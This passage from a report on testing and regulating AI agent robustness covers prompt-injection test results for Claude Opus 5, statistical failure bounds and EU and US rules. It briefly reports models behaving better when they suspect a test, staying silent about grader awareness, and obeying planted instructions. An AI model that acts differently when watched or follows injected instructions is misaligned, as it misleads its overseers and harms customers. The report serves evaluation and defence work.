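Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. If these were independent random draws from all the scenarios of interest, the upper bound on the share that an attacker could breach would be 2.3%. The attacker had ten attempts in each scenario, but using all 1,290 attempts to claim a bound of 0.23% would be wrong, because attempts in the same scenario share a task and an environment and so are not independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a similar warning about test results from several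 AI developers.

The zero result also applies only with auto mode on. Auto mode combines the probes and the action classifier described earlier. Without these safeguards, attackers breached 11 of the 129 scenarios (8.5%) when the model reasoned before acting and 15 (11.6%) when it didn't. Anthropic ran the test in its Claude Cowork product, where the probes stay on even if a user turns auto mode off. It did not report results for the probes alone, so the test doesn't show how well users are protected with auto mode off.

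Even with auto mode on, the 2.3% bound doesn't apply to ordinary browsing or to future attacks. Anthropic selected environments in which the agent would always see the attack, not a random sample of web pages or future attacks.

Testing an agent on a random sample of ordinary requests doesn't show how often it will fail when an attacker chooses the input. Suppose the shop draws 3,000 customer requests at random and the agent handles them all correctly. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 0.1%, or at most about 10 failures a day among 10,000 ordinary requests. But the bound applies only to the mix of requests the shop sampled from, and an attacker who finds a request that fails can send only that request.

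If the agent fails once in $n$ trials, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so the shop would need about 4,700 trials to show a rate below 0.1%. If the shop fixes the mistake, it needs a new sample of requests for the next test, because it has adjusted the agent to the old ones.

### When the test itself is wrong

Some recorded failures are caused by mistakes in the answer key. An audit cited by Rabanser and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser's team removed these tasks, accuracy rose and the agents' stated confidence matched their results better. The original key had made some agents look overconfident when they were right. The shop should therefore have two people separately decide the correct outcome of each test case, then discuss any disagreements.

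An agent can also do well on a test because it saw the cases in training or can find the answers online. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of their tasks. The shop can change the names, dates and amounts for every test, and keep some recent conversations out of the agent's training data.

Language models often grade the results, and they make mistakes. Kaynar and colleagues asked two models to sort 216 runs into categories such as "retry loop" and "fabrication". The models chose the same category for only 67% of the runs. When they instead compared each final answer with the known correct one, they agreed on 94%. In an early version of the monitoring system, a model that had to detect fabricated answers without a reference answer rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

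Code can check most of the refund agent's results by comparing the database with the expected refund. But this would miss a reply that revealed another customer's address, so the shop also has to check what the agent writes.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real customers. Opus 5 mentioned suspecting a test less often than three other recent Claude models, but Anthropic doesn't know why. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity also found cases where the model was aware of a grader and didn't mention it, so a lack of such remarks doesn't show that a model is unaware of the test. The shop can make test cases as similar to real requests as possible, and later compare the test results with a sample of real cases that staff have checked. Models can also mistake real systems for part of a simulation, as they did in the cybersecurity incidents.

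### Thresholds for release

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that an organisation require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from an isolated trial to production, much as aviation systems need certification before they enter service. They consider these thresholds necessary but not sufficient, partly because developers can improve a score without fixing the underlying problem. The shop should set its thresholds before it sees the results, and include a minimum for how often the agent fulfils honest requests, so that an agent that refuses everyone can't pass.

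They also want stricter requirements for more autonomous agents. Unpredictable failures on a tenth of tasks may be unacceptable in an agent that acts alone but tolerable when a person checks the work, which they suggest is why coding assistants have become popular despite their mistakes.

The shop can apply this by increasing the agent's powers in stages. After 300 tests without a wrongful payment, which gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate of such payments, it might let the agent draft refunds for a clerk. After 3,000 such tests, it might let the agent pay up to $50 on its own. The bound would then be 0.1%, which at 10,000 ordinary requests a day allows about 10 wrongful payments, or $500 in losses. With a limit of $500 per refund, those losses could reach $5,000 a day. Keeping them at $500 would require a bound of 0.01%, and so 30,000 clean tests. A payment limit ten times lower therefore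 reduces the possible loss as much as ten times more testing. Fraud needs a separate threshold based on the adaptive attacks, because these bounds cover only ordinary requests.

Tests alone cannot establish extremely low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. For failures it can't tolerate, the shop needs limits that the agent cannot override.

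### Retesting after every change

A new model, a revised prompt or a different tool description can invalidate earlier test results. Terragni recommends running metamorphic tests again whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes, and watching for a rise in the failure rate. The shop should also repeat its fault tests and have attackers test the agent again.

The old and new versions of an agent should run on the same test cases with the same faults. Otherwise, one version could look better only because its tools failed less often. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) generates its faults from a fixed set of random seeds shared across methods.

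A model's provider may update a safeguard or start sending certain requests to an older model, as Anthropic did with possible cyberattacks. The shop should therefore run a small set of tests on a regular schedule, even when its own staff have changed nothing.

### Monitoring and incidents

Real requests will include situations that no tester thought of, but they come without correct answers to compare the agent's responses against. Complaints reveal only some failures, because customers who receive money they aren't owed rarely report it. Staff should check a random sample of completed cases, including ones that look successful. They should also look for unusual patterns, such as several customers citing the same invented approval, or a sudden rise in payments that the software blocks.

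When staff find a wrongful refund, they should lower the agent's payment limit or pause the agent while they investigate. They need the full record of the case, including the messages, the tool outputs, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. They can then search past cases for the same pattern, reverse the payments where possible and correct the cause. They should also add the case and several variations of it to the permanent tests.

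Searching past cases can uncover failures that nobody has reported. Anthropic found its three incidents, the earliest from April, only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review old test records. By the end of July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

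## Laws and standards for robustness

The shop sets its own thresholds for releasing the refund agent, but a government could also set rules. It could require a result, such as no more than one wrongful payment in 10,000 requests, or a process, such as tests by adaptive attackers before release. It could make developers publish their safety plans and report failures, or make them pay an outside auditor to check their work. It could also let developers build what they like but make them pay for any harm that results.

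A developer can follow a required process carefully and still release an agent that fails. A rule that requires a result avoids this problem, but only if someone can measure the result. Liability does not require anyone to measure robustness in advance, but it works only if victims notice the harm and can prove what caused it.

Liability already applies to ordinary agents. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), five researchers write that the Air Canada case made organisations legally responsible for what their agents output. That may overstate the ruling's reach, because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries, damaged property and lost data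 caused by defects, even if the manufacturers weren't negligent. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whose refund was wrongly refused would need to use other law.

### The EU's robustness requirement

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a robust result. Its Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and controlling borders. The second can include AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices or lifts. A refund agent is in neither group, but if the shop used the same model to screen job applicants, that system would normally be high-risk.

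According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. The article doesn't set a number for that level, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy and robustness. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, they must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested.

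Article 15 treats accidents and attacks separately. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers can achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. A system must also resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must address attacks that include adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

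Prompt injection isn't on the list, but a planted instruction seems to fit the article's description of adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It is unclear whether a lying user, such as a job applicant who invents a qualification, is an "unauthorised third party", because the applicant has permission to use the system and exploits no technical flaw. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

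The article also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. An agent that retrains on its own past decisions could create a feedback loop in which each mistaken approval makes the next one more likely.

Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. Outside bodies mainly inspect certain biometric systems and products whose own safety laws require outside inspection. A 2026 amendment created a category for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". Outside bodies use this category to describe the systems they are qualified to assess, and being in it does not make an agent high-risk.

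The Act also has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is one of them. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required their developers to carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. The model inside the refund agent may therefore fall under the Act even though the agent does not. However, the tests are meant to find large-scale risks, so a model could pass them and still grant refunds to anyone who invents a convincing reason.

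### Later dates and unfinished standards

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The main reasons lawmakers gave were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

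Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling units of the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For agents, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying language model as a significant change. Developers often replace the model, and the new one can behave very differently under attack.

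The Act does not define "appropriate", so the people who write the harmonised standards will decide much of what Article 15 means in practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a system follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

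EN 18286 was the first standard to be finished. It sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. The Commission had requested a new standard because the aims of ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard, did not match the Act's. A provider can use EN 18286 to show that it has sound procedures, but not that its agent resists attack.

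The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. According to StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, its scope includes the attacks named in Article 15, and its drafters aim to provide "objective criteria". Public consultation ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) lists a formal vote among the later stages.

A high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital parts, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the provider's official declaration covers them. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard for that law came out on 18 November.

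Outsiders have found it hard to follow how these standards are developed. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Voluntary guidance from NIST and ISO/IEC

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives researchers and regulators common names for attacks. It groups attacks on generative models by whether the attacker is targeting availability, integrity or privacy, or is attempting misuse, which means getting a model to help with something its developer has forbidden. It also separates attacks that a user types directly from instructions planted in material the model reads. A company could use these categories to write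 its threat model, but the taxonomy doesn't set a limit on how many attacks may succeed.

In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on securing agents. It described three risks: attacks, backdoors deliberately built into a model, and harm from models that nobody has tampered with. In February it also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to develop standards for secure agents that can work together. Neither step created a legal requirement.

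Researchers at Princeton University focused mainly on the third risk in their response to the request. They argued that an agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts is a security weakness as well as an inconvenience, because it doesn't enforce the shop's policy consistently. In their view, NIST's existing security guidance deals with attackers but doesn't fully cover such failures. They asked NIST to standardise tests with repeated runs, reworded inputs and faulty tools, to check the quality of benchmarks, and to write separate guidance for fields such as healthcare, finance and customer service.

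The international bodies ISO and IEC have published two documents on the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) sets requirements for using formal methods, which prove that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a defined range. The user has to choose the property and the range. That is feasible for a network that reads a temperature sensor between −40 and 60 degrees, but nobody can define as precisely the range of delivery comments an agent might read.

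### US state laws

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models. The laws apply to the companies that develop these models, with the strictest requirements for the largest ones. They do not cover a shop that builds an agent on someone else's model.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A fraudster who got the refund agent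 to pay out $99,800 a day would take more than 27 years to cause $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

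Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, beginning in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a developer did what it promised, but can't check whether it met a target for resisting prompt injection unless the developer's plan sets one.

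None of the three laws sets a level of robustness. They could still improve robustness indirectly. A developer that has to describe its safeguards in public may take more care over them, and other developers could learn from incident reports which attacks work.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What it requires | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | A result, with no number | December 2027 or August 2028 |
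| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A process and incident reports | August 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Payment for certain harms | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Published plans and incident reports | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published plans and incident reports | January 2027 |
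| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the above, plus outside audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| NIST taxonomy and ISO/IEC 24029 | Anyone who chooses to use them | Nothing by law | Already published |

None of these rules would require the shop to make its refund agent robust. The shop's main legal incentive to do so comes from the kind of liability Air Canada faced and from ordinary consumer and data protection law.

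### Proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major AI proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None had become law by then. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

The proposals differ most in what they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its provision most relevant to agents would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

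### What aviation adds to testing

US aviation has a strict target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing alone can't demonstrate that this target is met, because it would take about three billion failure-free hours, and any major design change would restart the count.

Engineers instead test parts of the system to a lower standard and combine them. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours. Testers can support that figure with 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 computers can complete in about four months. If an aircraft carries two such computers and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in a given hour is

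$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$$

This is ten times better than the target. But some faults, such as a mistake in shared software, can disable both computers at once. Let $q$ be the chance that one computer fails in a given hour, and $\beta$ the share of its failures that also disable the other. The chance of losing both is then about

$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2$$

If only 1% of failures affect both computers, the result is about $10^{-7}$, which is 100 times worse than the target. To meet the target, no more than about one failure in 11,000 can affect both. Aircraft designers therefore often use different hardware and software for their backup systems.

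Ordinary code that checks a refund against the shop's records is a much better backup for a language model than a second language model, because the code fails for different reasons. An attack that works on one language model often works on another, and an attacker can also search for a message that fools both. Hashemi Rad and colleagues added a second model to check an agent's actions, and it prevented few failures.

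Aviation engineers also need evidence about the design itself. Under DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, they link the code to written requirements and the requirements to tests. Developers can do this for the code that checks payments but not for a language model, because nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement such as "never refund the same order twice".

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University describe safety methods from other industries. They say US nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. They also point to SOTIF, a car safety standard that covers cases where every part works as designed but the car still does something unsafe. An agent that follows an instruction planted by an attacker is a similar case, because no tool breaks and no error appears.

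The last element is learning from accidents and near misses. In the US, the Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of safety problems and keeps the reporters anonymous. The Princeton researchers want a similar system for agents, in which each report would give the cause of the failure, such as inconsistent behaviour or misplaced confidence. It would cover many failures that the state laws leave out. For example, if ten shops each lost $5,000 to the same trick, none of the losses would be reportable under SB 53, but reporting them to the new system could warn other shops.

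The comparison with aviation is limited because the target of one failure per billion hours concerns accidents. Airlines deal with hijackers through separate measures, such as passenger screening and locked cockpit doors. A failure rate per hour is much less meaningful when someone can cause the same failure at will than when failures occur by chance.

### Whether the law should set numbers

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that regulators can enforce it. Under Article 15, a provider and a regulator could argue for years over whether an agent that resists 97% of attacks has an "appropriate" level of security. A number would also protect careful developers from competitors who save money by skipping tests.

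The threshold would have to depend on the use. IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, sets stricter targets for failures with worse consequences, and the Princeton University researchers recommend that NIST's guidance for agents do the same. They expect that agents working alone in critical infrastructure, or where failures could be catastrophic for public safety, will need success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%. In March 2026 they wrote that no agent came close to these rates. At 10,000 requests a day, a 99.999% success rate means one failure every ten days, and a developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to demonstrate that rate.

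One objection is that developers will aim for the required number rather than for robustness, for example by making agents refuse more honest customers, so the law would also need to set a minimum for how many honest requests agents complete. The test may also contain mistakes, as τ-bench's airline tasks did, so a company could fail a legal test because the answer key was wrong.

Tests of resistance to attack also go out of date quickly. If the law had limited successful attacks to 5%, Claude Opus 5 would have passed Anthropic's September coding tests with the earlier automatic attacker and failed with the stronger one. Developers could train against the attacks if they were published, but couldn't check their own compliance if the attacks were kept secret. A regulator could pay for new attacks at each assessment, but then different companies would face different tests.

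A threshold for the model alone would also leave out the system around it. Under a 1% limit, Claude Opus 4.8 would have failed Anthropic's July browsing tests without its added safeguards but passed with them, so a product could be legal even though the model it is built on was not. The right limit also depends on how much money the agent can pay out.

These objections are much stronger for attacks than for accidents. A regulator can take a random sample of ordinary requests and count the failures, so a numerical limit for a particular use is workable if someone has checked the answer key. A law on attacks could more usefully require new tests by independent attackers before each major release, publication of the attacks' success rates with and without safeguards, and fixed limits on what an agent can do without approval. Regulators could check all of these without agreeing on one acceptable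 attack success rate.
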